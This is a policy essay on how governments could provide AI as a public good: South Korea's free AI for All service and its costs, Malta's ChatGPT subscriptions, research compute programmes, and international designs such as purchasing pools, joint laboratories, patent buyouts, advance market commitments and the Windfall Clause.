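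South Korea is backing a contest to build an AI model that is among the world's best. In August 2026 it narrowed the contest to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. The four teams in that round averaged 22.5 points out of 40 on standard tests, and none reached 30. On 2 December the National Assembly approved 9.4 trillion won ($6.5 billion) for the science ministry's AI programmes in 2027 (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*). About 4.6 trillion won of that budget will pay for chips, data and people to start building a top-tier model. At its rate of capital spending in the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft would spend that much in about eight days.

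### Running a free service

South Korea plans to launch AI for All on 15 December 2026. Three groups built it, led by the phone companies SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, which owns the country's main messaging app (The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026)). The service combines a general chatbot with help on matters such as taxes and official certificates. The science minister told the cabinet that its technology is almost 90 percent as good as some foreign companies' paid services (AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026)). He was describing his own project, and the figure means little without a named test.

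People will be able to reach the agents by phone call, text message and messaging app, according to Nam's *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026). The agency in charge plans to offer agents in 2027 that book train tickets and alert people to benefits they could claim, and it is still working out safeguards with the companies (최, *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"*, 2026).

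Officials explained in 안's *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스* (2026) that the companies must provide the basic functions free and without usage limits, but may charge for extra features or show advertisements with them. At least half of the AI models behind the service must be South Korean. The companies may use foreign models only for functions that domestic ones cannot yet handle.

The number of people such a service can support depends mainly on its chips. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, works through an estimate that amounts to this formula:

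daily users = (G × s × 86,400) / (k × T)

South Korea's government offered a leading operator 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each of which can write about 10,000 tokens per second with a medium-sized model. If each person asks four questions a day and gets 500 tokens in reply to each, and peak demand is six times the average, the chips can serve about 18.4 million people a day, fewer than the roughly 23 million South Koreans who already use generative AI.

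The government's plans for 2027 are more cautious. Its draft budget gave AI for All 250 billion won ($170 million), enough to rent about 2,000 B200 chips and serve about 10 million people a day, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, 2026). Under Nam's assumptions, 2,000 chips could serve 144 million people, about 14 times as many. Officials therefore seem to expect larger models, longer conversations or both.

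The 2027 budget is about $3.30 per resident, slightly less than the roughly $4 per American that GPS costs each year. But it covers daily use by only about a fifth of the population, at about $17 a year per user, and serving everyone every day at that rate would take about $900 million a year. The government also wants to give every citizen a personal agent, which could raise the cost much further. With unlimited free use, heavy users of paid services would have good reason to move their work to the free service.

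### Buying access from a company

On 16 May 2026, Malta became the first country to agree with OpenAI to give all its citizens ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's assistant (OpenAI, 2026). The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the offer lasts one year per person and includes residents who are not citizens. Recipients must first complete a free course on using AI, which the University of Malta designed. They must also be registered with the country's online identity system (Min, 2026, *Malta offers free ChatGPT Plus access to its citizens*).

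A government can hand out subscriptions quickly because it needs no chips or engineers, and people get a product close to the frontier. The course also teaches some of the skills that many people lack. But at the American list price of $20 a month, each subscription costs $240 a year, about 14 times what South Korea expects to spend on each daily user. If everyone took part, the total would be about $137 million a year for Malta's 570,000 or so people and $12.5 billion for South Korea's 52 million, almost twice the South Korean science ministry's AI budget for 2027. A government buying in bulk would presumably pay far less, and many people would never sign up.

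The United States has bought something narrower, an improved help desk rather than a free general assistant. America.gov, which opened in September 2026 with Google as technology partner, answers questions using more than 29,000 official sources, but it cannot yet handle applications or renewals (Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*).

### Paying for researchers' computing

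Many governments buy computing time for researchers and companies instead of AI for the public. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Federal agencies contributed some of the computing, and companies donated the rest, including about $30 million worth from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. By 2025 the pilot had supported several hundred research projects. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years, less than South Korea's budget for one year's work on a top-tier model.

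The European Union's plan is larger. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It first expected to fund four or five. Companies are to pay much of the cost and will be among the main users. South Korea's government will have 16,832 chips to allocate in 2027. 최 reports that it plans to take chips back from users who leave them mostly idle, which is sensible when university laboratories are short of them. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants a fixed share of the chips reserved for universities and small firms, so that the largest companies do not get most of them.

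These programmes may produce useful models and train people who can run them. They don't give a nurse or a farmer anything directly, so they resemble public funding for plant breeding more than the free GPS signal.

### The case for public AI

The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition of researchers and campaigners, defines public AI in three parts. Public access means that everyone can use essential capabilities free or at cost. Public accountability means that the public has ultimate control over what developers build. Permanent public goods are systems with steady funding and rules that stop a company from taking them private. Apertus meets much of this definition, while Malta's one-year subscription provides only access.

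The coalition mainly argues that people could become dependent on private AI companies. Search engines, social networks and app stores attracted people with cheap services, and once users could no longer easily leave, prices rose and quality fell. AI companies are also offering affordable services while they compete for users. Regulation can restrain them, but the coalition thinks it gives citizens no way to steer what gets built. A good public option would give everyone an alternative, which would put pressure on private companies even if most people never used it.

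This is a reasonable worry, though the evidence from AI so far is mixed. People can switch chatbots in minutes, which was never true of Facebook. An agent that knows someone's work, contacts and bank account would be harder to replace, so the argument will probably get stronger. A public option also puts competitive pressure on companies only if it is good enough for people to switch to.

### Objections and replies

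A government's own model is likely to trail the frontier, as Apertus does. Most people don't need the best model to understand a tax form or draft a letter, but firms relying on a weaker one would be at a disadvantage against rivals with the newest agents. A government could instead host another developer's open-weight model. This costs far less than training its own and would usually give people better answers, but the government would depend on that developer for the next version.

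Public budgets can also lapse. In a talk that Aspen Digital published, Brandon Jackson, who works on public AI, argues that relying on the state for everything is unsustainable, and that a public AI utility should charge enough to cover its costs and upkeep, as water companies do. He adds that charging gives an institution a reason to win users. The early BBC earned money from sales of radio sets, so it had to make programmes that people would buy a set to hear. Most people in a rich country could afford $17 a year. But a utility that must charge has to exclude people who don't pay, unless richer customers cover their costs, so Jackson's proposal gives up free access for everyone, the main feature of GPS.

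Surveillance is a more serious concern. An AI service's operator receives every question users ask, whereas GPS receivers send nothing. The South Korean service will detect its users' locations to offer relevant help. Its operators hold the data, and officials have promised to watch closely how they use it. President Lee Jae-myung has suggested that people could receive a "data dividend" in return for sharing records of their AI use. Lee presents the project as protection against leaks of national data to foreign companies. That is a fair concern, but keeping data in the country doesn't protect people from their own government.

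Governments can censor chatbots they don't own, as China does by requiring private ones to uphold "core socialist values". But a government that pays for the main assistant could shape its answers more quietly, through contracts. Publishing the weights, the training data and the charter, as the Apertus team did, lets outsiders check a model for such influence. Keeping the service separate from ministries and letting people use it without an identity check would also help, though a service that files people's taxes would need to identify them.

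Subsidies may also make users dependent on one supplier. When Malta's free year ends, many people will have grown used to ChatGPT and will have to pay or lose it. In September 2026 OpenAI offered US federal, state, local and tribal governments free licences, which normally cost $15 per user per month, and half-price usage (OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). The offer saves public money, but offices that build their work around one assistant will find it hard to leave when prices change.

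South Korea's design avoids some of this. It pays three competing groups, and officials have suggested replacing any that attract very few users. At least 30 percent of the service's AI use must come from domestic models made by other companies. The rules protect the national industry, but people may get worse answers as a result. A government could instead give each person a credit to spend with any approved provider, which would keep suppliers competing without limiting the choice to domestic ones.

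Ko objects that a state chatbot could take customers from private companies, and would rather the government bought from them. This objection applies less to AI for All, since private companies run it, than to a chatbot that a ministry builds itself.

### How far the comparison with GPS holds

Taxpayers had already paid for GPS as a military system by the time civilians used it widely, but no government has built a frontier model for its own use that it could now open to the public. Armed forces buy AI from the same companies as everyone else, and a military that trained a much stronger model would have good reason to keep it secret. A government therefore has to justify the cost of public AI by its benefits to the public, and do so again in each year's budget.

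GPS also had hardly any private competition when it began, whereas free chatbots already reach more than a billion people a week. A state AI service would have to persuade people to switch, so its benefits would probably come from offering what companies don't, such as help with public services, support for neglected languages, or unlimited use for people who can't afford a subscription.

The most important difference between GPS and AI is the cost of an extra user, which is zero for GPS and about $17 a year for daily use of South Korea's AI service. A government would therefore probably limit a free AI service to its own residents. Malta requires a local online identity, and South Korea is paying for its own residents. Offering South Korea's service to a billion people abroad would cost about $17 billion a year, about 13 times the American budget for GPS. A government might still pay to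 serve some foreigners, as Britain does with the BBC World Service, but it would do so as aid or to gain influence, and could stop at any time.

Apertus is a published model, so people in any country can download it, and Switzerland pays nothing more when they run it. The smaller version is about 4 gigabytes when compressed, so it fits on an ordinary laptop and works without an internet connection. A clinic in Malawi could use it without asking permission, though free online chatbots would give better answers whenever the clinic had a connection.

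## Could an international body spread AI's benefits, as the CGIAR spreads crops?

South Korea and Malta pay for their own residents to use AI, but countries that cannot afford this have to find outside help. CGIAR met a similar need in farming by getting many donors to pay for research that any country could use. Anyone setting up an equivalent for AI would first have to decide what it should share.

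One of the three options Dennis and colleagues describe is for governments and companies to share the resources used to build AI, namely computing time, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. This appeals most to governments that want to depend less on foreign companies. But each resource is of limited use without the others. A country with no engineers can make little use of chips, and training engineers helps little if they then leave. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

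Sharing access to finished systems is simpler, and could be done through subsidies, lower prices in poor countries or open weights. In early 2025, having Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a million tokens and write another million each month cost $18, or about 9 percent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. The remaining option is to share the money that AI earns, which recipients could spend on clinics or roads if they needed those more than AI.

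### Objections to sharing

Apart from the worry that markets will spread AI anyway, Dennis and colleagues raise four objections.

Sharing AI's benefits may be politically impossible. Rich countries agreed long ago to give 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid, but only five of 31 exceeded that target in 2023. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to give equal shares to each country or to each person, and whom to trust with distribution where government is weak. Dennis and colleagues reply that some useful steps need no global deal, such as paying for internet connections and for AI tools that do one job in health or farming. This is a good answer for small programmes, but it does not show that countries could agree on a large one.

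Sharing may also make AI more dangerous, because it gives more people the means to misuse it and brings in more competitors, who may cut back on safety testing to keep up. The risk depends largely on what is shared and how. A tool that recognises crop diseases has little potential for misuse. API access lets the owner limit what users do, and a cloud company can check whether a customer is using donated computing time to train a risky model.

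The United States and China treat AI as a strategic asset, so they may refuse to share the most important parts. Rivalry can also motivate sharing, as it did when the United States funded rice research in Asia during the Cold War. Governments sometimes cooperate even with rivals they distrust. For example, the United States shares satellite-tracking data with China because a collision in orbit would harm both. But Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important, which is also when countries without it would lose most.

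For recipients, the most serious objection is the risk of coercion. If a country runs its tax office on a foreign model, the supplier can tell it to change its policies or lose the model. A leading state could even restrict trade in AI, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. Dennis and colleagues want recipients to help design any scheme and suppliers to give credible assurances, but they do not say what would make an assurance credible.

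### Four possible designs

Existing international bodies offer at least four models.

| | Adaptation network | Purchasing pool | Joint laboratory | Safety bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | CGIAR | Gavi | CERN, Intelsat | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Members | Donors, research centres and national teams | Donors and poorer countries | Governments that share the cost | Countries with frontier AI and countries without it |
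| Money | Grants | Grants, plus small payments from recipients | Contributions based on income or use | Offers from suppliers, plus a small common fund |
| Output | Adapted models, data and tests | Subscriptions or computing time | A jointly owned model or service | Access for countries that accept safety rules |
| Control | Anyone can use the results | The pool picks suppliers, who can still cut it off | Members vote | Suppliers decide, and inspectors check |

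### A network that adapts models

CIMMYT crossed wheat centrally, and national programmes tested the results and bred from them. An AI network could divide the work in a similar way. A regional centre would collect text and speech in, say, the languages of Malawi and Zambia, and fine-tune an open-weight model on them. National teams would try the model in clinics and with farm advisers and send back records of its mistakes, as wheat breeders sent back yield data. The centre would use those records to develop the next version.

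Jacaranda Health in Kenya and SEA-LION in Singapore already do parts of this work. An international network would mainly add money for countries poorer than Singapore and keep teams from collecting the same data twice. The UN scientific panel's November 2026 brief on capacity-building supports writing test questions with native speakers, which is one part of the work.

An adapted model goes out of date much faster than a wheat variety. But a team can reuse the data and tests to adapt and check next year's model, so they outlast any one model, much as CGIAR's genebanks outlast any one variety. The network should therefore treat the data and tests as its main product.

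A network of forty teams with $5 million a year each would cost $200 million a year, a fifth of CGIAR's budget. Extending the smaller Apertus model took a little over $1 million of computing, and salaries and data collection would probably cost more than that. However, the network would pay for models but not for the phones, data plans or staff time needed to use them, so on its own it could run into the same problem CGIAR had in Africa.

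### Buying access together

Gavi adds up how many doses of a vaccine poor countries need, and UNICEF invites manufacturers to bid for the combined order. The poorest countries pay 20 cents a dose, donors pay the rest, and countries pay more as their incomes rise until they cover the full cost. Large, predictable orders attracted more manufacturers. In 2016 UNICEF secured an average price of 84 cents a dose for a vaccine against five diseases, about half what it had been paying.

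Suppose that 40 countries want an AI agent for 5 million nurses, teachers and farm advisers, each of whom gives it one task a day. A pooled purchase might go like this:

1. Each country says how many people will use the agent, for what work and in which languages.
2. The pool turns these requests into one specification. It sets minimum scores on tests in each language, rules on who may keep users' data, and a limit on how often the service may fail.
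3. Companies bid. They can include owners of closed models and hosting firms that run open-weight ones. At the list prices for the small model used earlier, $49 per person per year, the order would cost $245 million a year.
4. The pool splits the order between at least two suppliers, to avoid COVAX's dependence on one. The contracts run for several years, but the price falls as the market price does, since a fixed price would soon be too high.
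5. If the size of the order earns a 30 percent discount, the bill falls to $172 million. Recipient countries pay a tenth, about $17 million, and donors pay $154 million.
6. Suppliers get paid for tasks completed to the agreed standard, which the pool checks by sampling, and lose part of the order if quality drops.

The same order on a frontier model would cost about $4.4 billion a year at list price, so the pool would have to choose the cheapest model that can do the work.

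Buying AI this way differs from buying vaccines. A vaccine maker with a guaranteed order can build another factory, but a pool buying AI competes for chips with some of the richest companies in the world. Users could resell cheap access, so suppliers would want to check their identities. If a supplier pulls out, a country keeps the vaccines already in its refrigerators, but an AI agent stops working the same day. Including an open-weight model reduces this risk because another host can run it.

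### A joint laboratory

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Members pay according to national income, and the laboratory does no military work. Its annual budget of about 1.2 billion Swiss francs would cover less than a week of Microsoft's capital spending. A joint laboratory that aimed to build frontier AI would therefore need a budget many times larger than CERN's.

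CERN can publish everything partly because hardly anyone can make money or weapons from a measurement of a particle's mass. Members of a joint AI laboratory would disagree over publication as soon as it trained a model that could break into computers. Dennis and colleagues mention a more limited version, in which members would share only a pool of computing time. This would avoid the disagreement over publication, but each team would have to build its own model.

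Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, is a closer match for frontier AI than the CGIAR, because one country controlled the technology when Intelsat began. In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, Comsat, to run satellite communications. Two years later the United States and ten other countries set up Intelsat, with Comsat as manager and owner of 61 percent. Members' shares later followed their use of the satellites, so the American share fell as other countries' use grew, and no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes. Intelsat charged the same rate for the same service everywhere, which helped countries with little traffic. It grew to more than 100 members before governments privatised it in 2001.

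Other countries accepted American dominance of Intelsat at first because they had no satellites and because the rules gave them more say over time. But the Soviet Union and its allies founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. In the same decade, the United States refused to launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites unless their owners promised not to compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments then paid for their own rocket, Ariane. As with GPS and Galileo, dependence on the United States led countries that could afford an alternative to build one.

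An AI version of the Comsat arrangement would need an American or Chinese company to accept foreign shareholders whose votes grow over time. Comsat gained a world market by accepting them, but the leading AI companies already have a world market, so they have less reason to agree.

### How well the nuclear bargain worked

In his 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology share its peaceful uses under international supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries able to help them develop it commit to doing so. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate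 disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good record of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because countries such as West Germany and Japan also relied on American protection. Inspectors did not discover Iraq's secret weapons programme until 1991, and North Korea joined the treaty, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

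The promised benefits have been small. About 30 countries generate nuclear power, most of them rich or large, and Africa has a single plant, in South Africa. The IAEA's technical cooperation fund receives less than €100 million a year in voluntary contributions. It pays for useful work, such as cancer radiotherapy and the release of sterile insects to wipe out pests, but these benefits probably persuaded few governments to forgo nuclear weapons.

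Sharing nuclear technology also helped some countries move towards nuclear weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The suppliers responded by agreeing among themselves to restrict sensitive exports, which many developing countries saw as a breach of the promise to share. Researchers disagree about how general the danger is. Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to get the bomb, partly because they attract more scrutiny and have more to lose from sanctions. Both findings can be right, since a government that already wants a weapon has a reason to ask for help.

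Parts of the nuclear model transfer badly to AI. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but copying a file of model weights leaves the original intact. However, a supplier can withdraw API access within minutes if a country breaks its commitments, which it cannot do with a reactor.

The larger difficulty is that most countries that would receive AI access could not train a frontier model anyway, so a promise not to would achieve little. Countries such as West Germany and Sweden could have built a bomb, so it was worth offering them something in return for a promise not to. With AI, the main dangers come from the companies and states that would be providing the access. Dennis and colleagues suggest that sharing could persuade a country trailing in AI to stop racing, since losing would do it less harm. They also cite a model of competition in which sharing has the opposite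 effect, because it narrows the gap and tempts the trailing country to race.

A bargain might still work with countries that have something to trade, such as those that make chip equipment or host large data centres. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). If such a body existed, access could go to countries that helped enforce its rules, and the companies would have to accept the testing.

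### What exists in late 2026

The United Nations has a plan for a fund to build AI capacity. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes a July 2025 report on how every country could reach the UN's target, a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". In a later speech published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres listed possible sources of support, including philanthropic money, cheap loans and donated computing credits, and proposed regional centres and fellowships.

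In February 2026 Guterres asked for $3 billion, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In a speech quoted by UN India, he called it "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". The sum is about three years of CGIAR's budget. It would cover the donors' share of the small-model purchase described above for nearly 20 years, or the full cost of the frontier version for about eight months.

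In July, The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that Guterres had not yet presented his recommendations for the fund. There seems to be no published total for the money pledged. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so the fund will also need his successor's support.

The UN's other new bodies discuss and advise. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva in July, where the scientific panel presented its preliminary report (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)). The panel assesses evidence and has no money to distribute, but a fund would need impartial advice on what to buy, and the panel could give it.

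China has gone further in building an institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. Ten are African and twelve are Asian, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). At least five more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). China's state news agency says the organisation will help make AI an international public good (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

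Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching supply and demand among members, building capacity, coordinating standards and encouraging open-source development, but none of those he lists obliges China to supply a particular model or any chips. A council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Members pay on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, and WAICO can also accept gifts and earn money from projects.

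The agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it, and members can leave with a year's notice. With only three members, two would make a quorum, so Magliveras worries that WAICO could start out as little more than a bilateral arrangement. He expects it to appeal mainly to countries in Asia and Africa, and thinks some groups of states, such as the European Union, will never want to join.

China itself made the most concrete offer so far. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is roughly eight people per country each year across about 130 developing countries. The training is useful, as CIMMYT's field courses were, but it won't put AI in many clinics.

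The United States prefers to export AI. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, with help from federal lenders. Two months later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Official finance for AI exports had been small. Dennis and colleagues report that the US export bank authorised nearly $8 million for AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023. The previous administration had pledged $100 million through a partnership to widen access to AI in developing countries.

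The American programme sells to customers, while WAICO offers membership. Either could lower costs for a country that bargains well, especially one that can seek terms from both, but neither gives recipients a right to continued supply.

### Why a promise to share may not be believed

A country that relies on donated AI will often let its own system lapse, because running both is expensive. Relying on the gift makes sense only if

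p × B − (1 − p) × L > O

where p is the chance that the supply continues, B is the value of the foreign AI while it lasts, L is the loss if the supplier cuts it off, and O is the value of the country's own weaker system. Suppose B is $100 million, L is $150 million and O is $20 million. The country should accept only if it thinks the supply is at least 68 percent likely to continue. If it keeps a copy of an open-weight model that it can switch to, and this reduces L to $30 million, it can accept at 38 percent.

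Governments have reason to choose a low p. Rich countries ordered vaccines ahead of COVAX, and the United States froze most foreign aid and later barred foreigners from using two AI models. China can tighten its draft export controls. Even a sincere AI company may have to obey its government.

Donors can make their funding pledges more reliable by paying early or signing binding contracts. Five governments and the Gates Foundation did this in 2009, when they committed $1.5 billion to buy a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, and the World Bank guaranteed the funds. Manufacturers trusted the offer enough to supply the vaccine. A similar guarantee would protect an AI pool against a donor that changes its mind, but not against an export ban.

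The surest protection against being cut off is to give countries things that nobody can take back, such as model weights on a local server, trained staff and test data. Belonging to a large pool also helps a little, because cutting off 60 countries loses more goodwill than cutting off one, though India's 2021 vaccine export ban hit all of COVAX's members at once.

### Which design suits two rival suppliers

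Frontier AI comes from a few companies in two rival countries. A safety bargain is the hardest of the four to start because both governments must agree to it. A joint laboratory that included both countries would need them to pool their most valuable secrets. Without either country, the laboratory would need tens of billions of dollars to catch up, though a group of middle-sized countries might build a decent model that trails the frontier, as Switzerland has done alone on a small budget.

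A purchasing pool can work while the rivals are in dispute, and may benefit from the dispute by using one side's bid to seek better terms from the other. Its weak point is that either government can interrupt its supply. An adaptation network is less exposed because it starts with weights that are already public. If Chinese companies stopped releasing new ones, the network would suffer only gradually, as its existing models became outdated.

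The network and the pool also complement each other. The network would make models work in Chichewa or Khmer, and the pool would pay to run them for nurses who can't afford to. At the sizes assumed here, the two together would cost donors about $350 million a year, around a third of CGIAR's budget. That would bring a useful assistant to several million public workers, but it would not give a software firm in Lagos the same agents as its rival in London.

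Politics would still shape what the pool could buy. An American donor would probably object to paying for Chinese models, and China would have little reason to fund American ones. PEPFAR faced a milder version of this problem, and moved to Indian generic drugs only after American regulators had begun to approve them for the programme. An AI pool could similarly have an independent laboratory test every model, whatever its origin, and publish the results before anyone bids.

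## Who would pay, and would sharing the profits do instead?

American families donated dimes for the polio vaccine and expected nothing back, but the people paying for frontier AI expect a return. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. The gross proceeds were about $119.5 billion, including a sale of non-voting shares to seven chip and technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). Those proceeds were about twice what CGIAR cost over five decades. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

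Investors who buy at that price and want an 8 percent annual return need about $140 billion a year in dividends and growth in the company's value. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. It can't give away its main product, the way CERN gave away the web's software, unless somebody else repays the investors. A government could buy the rights, donors could promise to buy specific products, or companies could keep their models and share the profits.

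### Buying the rights and releasing them

In 1839 the French government bought the rights to the daguerreotype, the first widely used form of photography, and let anyone use it. In return, its inventor Louis Daguerre got a pension of 6,000 francs a year for life, and the son of his late partner got 4,000. The government called the release a gift to the whole world, but Daguerre had taken out a patent in England a few days earlier, so photographers there still needed a licence.

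The hard part of such a purchase is the price. An inventor will exaggerate what a patent is worth, and officials can't easily check. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer, in *Patent Buyouts*, proposed using an auction to find out. The hypothetical vaccine from earlier, which cost $1 billion to develop and $2 a dose to make, shows how it would work:

1. The government invites companies to bid for the patent. Its owner could sell 100 million doses at $20 and make $18 on each, so a well-informed company would bid up to $1.8 billion.
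2. The government offers the inventor the winning bid times a fixed markup. The markup reflects how much more inventions are typically worth to society than to their owners, and Kremer's earlier working paper, *Patent Buy-Outs*, suggests "perhaps two". The offer is therefore $3.6 billion.
3. If the inventor accepts, the government releases the patent. Competing manufacturers push the price down to about $2, and all one billion people can get a dose.
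4. In a few cases, picked at random, the highest bidder gets the patent instead and has to pay for it.

If no patents were actually sold, bidders would never have to pay and could name any figure. Slate described the idea as a coin flip after every auction, but Kremer would sell only a few patents, because each sale creates another monopoly.

Taxpayers would pay $3.60 per person vaccinated, compared with $1 if they had funded the research directly. In return, they would avoid having to pick projects in advance and would pay nothing for failures. Rivals would also have no reason to develop near-copies to take some of the patent owner's sales. The same markup wouldn't suit every invention, though. Measured by what people would pay, this vaccine is worth only 1.25 times as much to society as to its owner, although that measure undervalues its benefit to the poor.

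Collusion is a bigger weakness. Suppose the government sells one patent in ten, and a friend of the inventor bids $2.3 billion instead of $1.8 billion. Nine times in ten, the government pays the inventor an extra $1 billion, and the other time the friend overpays by $500 million. The two could split the gain. Basing the offer on the third-highest bid would help, since the inventor would then need several bidders to collude.

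Galasso, Mitchell and Virag, in *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts*, study a different approach, in which the government bases the payment on how well the product sells. Inventors can then inflate their own sales to get a higher payment.

### Why a frontier model is hard to buy out

Almost no government could afford to buy a whole frontier AI company. At Kremer's markup, Anthropic alone would cost $3.5 trillion, about half of what the US federal government spends in a year. Most of the price would be for models that don't exist yet.

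A government could instead buy the rights to one model. Suppose the model stays near the best for six months and brings in revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, and half of that revenue is left after paying to run the chips. Its owner would earn $17 billion, and the buyout price would be $34 billion. The government would have to buy the next model six months later, so buying each of one company's newest models would cost about $68 billion a year. That is more than CGIAR has cost in its entire history, and it doesn't include the chips needed to run the models. The one-half share is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if it were much lower.

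The auction would also work badly. Bidders can read a patent before deciding what to offer, but a closed model is secret. The companies best able to value it are its developer's rivals, who would learn a good deal from inspecting it, and the occasional sale could give one of them a competitor's best product. The government might also be unwilling to release a model that could break into computers, even after buying it.

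Buyouts suit things that are cheap to copy, safe to publish and useful for many years. Recorded speech in a neglected language would qualify, as would a drug discovered with AI. Governments that want AI to benefit poor countries may get more from buying out one such drug than from owning a year-old AI model.

### Promising to buy a specific product

An advance market commitment leaves the rights with the company and guarantees it customers. The best-known example is for pneumococcal vaccines, which protect children against a common cause of pneumonia and meningitis. Rich countries already had the vaccines, but manufacturers had little reason to build factories for countries that could pay only a few dollars a dose.

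The donors' $1.5 billion topped up the price paid to manufacturers. Each manufacturer that joined promised to supply a set number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return it got a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the target of 200 million doses a year, paid as an extra $3.50 per dose until the share ran out. In 2010 Pfizer and GSK each promised 30 million doses a year, which earned each of them 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. That covered the top-up on each company's first 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply. After that, each had to keep selling at $3.50 or less.

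*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that manufacturers had supplied enough vaccine to immunise more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The vaccine also spread through poor countries faster than the rotavirus vaccine, which protects against severe diarrhoea and arrived at around the same time without a commitment. Kremer helped to develop the idea of these commitments, so he is not a neutral judge. One comparison between two vaccines also can't show how much the commitment contributed.

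The commitment probably did little to spur the invention, because the Pfizer and GSK vaccines were already close to approval when donors signed. It mostly paid for factories. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that most of the money went to two companies that were already earning billions from the same vaccines in rich countries. A cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India, at about $2 a dose, became available only around the end of the decade.

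A commitment the size of the pneumococcal fund could not pay for a frontier model. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure, about 280 times that fund. But adapting an existing model to one job costs far less.

For AI that screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, for example, donors could promise suppliers an extra $2 for each of the first 50 million people screened, at a total cost of $100 million. Suppliers would have to reach a set accuracy on local patients and charge no more than 50 cents a screening afterwards. Donors would pay only for screening patients who could get treatment, and would pay nothing if no supplier met the standard.

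This avoids most of the problems with a buyout. The supplier can switch to a better model when one comes out, so donors don't end up owning an obsolete one. The model also stays on the supplier's servers, where the supplier can block misuse.

The terms would be hard to set. As in the purchasing pool, the price would have to fall over time. Donors could end up paying for a product that companies were about to offer anyway. Each commitment covers one job, so a country that wanted help with twenty jobs would need a separate specification and set of tests for each.

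### Sharing the profits instead

Another approach is to let AI companies charge what they like and share the profits afterwards. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that a company sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous compared with the world economy. Signing early costs little because the company probably won't get that rich, but the promise would still hold if it did.

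One illustrative schedule works like income-tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a company would start paying once its annual profit passed $120 billion. Alphabet, which made about $100 billion in 2024, would have owed nothing. A company that made $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion.

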